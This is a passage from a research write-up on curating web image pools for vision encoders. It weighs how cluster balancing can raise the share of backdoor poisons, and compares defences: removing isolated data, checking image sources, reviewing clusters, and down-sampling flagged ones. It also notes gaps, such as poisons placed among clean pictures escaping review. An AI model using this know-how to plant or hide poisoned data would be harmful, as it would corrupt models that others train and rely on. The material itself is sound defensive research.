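Removing the most isolated 10 percent of the data cut the success rate of most backdoors to below 1 percent and hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. Much of the removed data was worthless, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. But accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is weak evidence of how well a model handles rare subjects outside them. Removing 10 percent of a 743-million-image pool would remove 74 million images, about three quarters of the size of the 100M-image corpus, from the same sparse regions that balancing draws on heavily.

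Losing rare groups could also make an encoder less fair. Vo and colleagues tested encoders on photographs of household objects from 54 countries. The encoder trained on balanced data recognised 66.7 percent of the photographs from low-income households, compared with 65.4 percent for the one trained on the raw pool and 64.6 percent for the one trained on images retrieved with ImageNet-1k. The differences are small, but they suggest that keeping unusual pictures helps.

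Knowing where images came from could help separate the two cases, because ten pictures of an instrument from ten sites are less suspicious than ten from one. How much it would help depends on how many innocent small clusters also come from a single source, and there seems to be no published count for web images. Huang and colleagues found one odd group of 798 similar birthday-cake pictures with identical captions, but they do not report whether the pictures came from one site. A pattern recovered from a model trained on these pictures worked as a trigger on 92 percent of test images, although nobody is known to have planted it. In the microscope data of Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues, about half of the top-level clusters held mainly healthy tissue from one of the two source collections. These are large clusters of medical images, but they show that a cluster can come mostly from one source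 for innocent reasons.

A curator can make this count in the pool by finding the most common source in each leaf. If 1 percent of 10 million leaves each came from a single source, reviewing those 100,000 leaves would take about 280 hours at ten seconds each. The same share of DINOv3's 200 million leaves would take about 5,600 hours. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a mosaic of each cluster and an average of its images, which could reveal a square in a fixed position but probably not a faint pattern. Nearly all the flagged leaves would be harmless. If ten of the 100,000 held poisons, reviewers would find one per 10,000 leaves they checked. Detectors that judge single images, such as the one Gupta and Passerone built, also flag mostly harmless images when poisons are rare.

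The review would still focus on the groups that gain most from balancing. These groups are small and separate, so clustering can find them. The review would miss poisons that the curation encoder places among clean pictures, but balancing gives those poisons no special advantage.

Instead of deleting flagged clusters, the curator could sample them at the average rate for the whole pool until someone has looked at them. In the 100M-image corpus, one or two of ten poisons in a flagged cluster would then remain on average, and their share would stay as it was in the pool instead of rising 7.4-fold. If the cluster held 1,000 pictures of a harmless subject, about 135 would remain, and a reviewer who recognised the subject could restore the rest.
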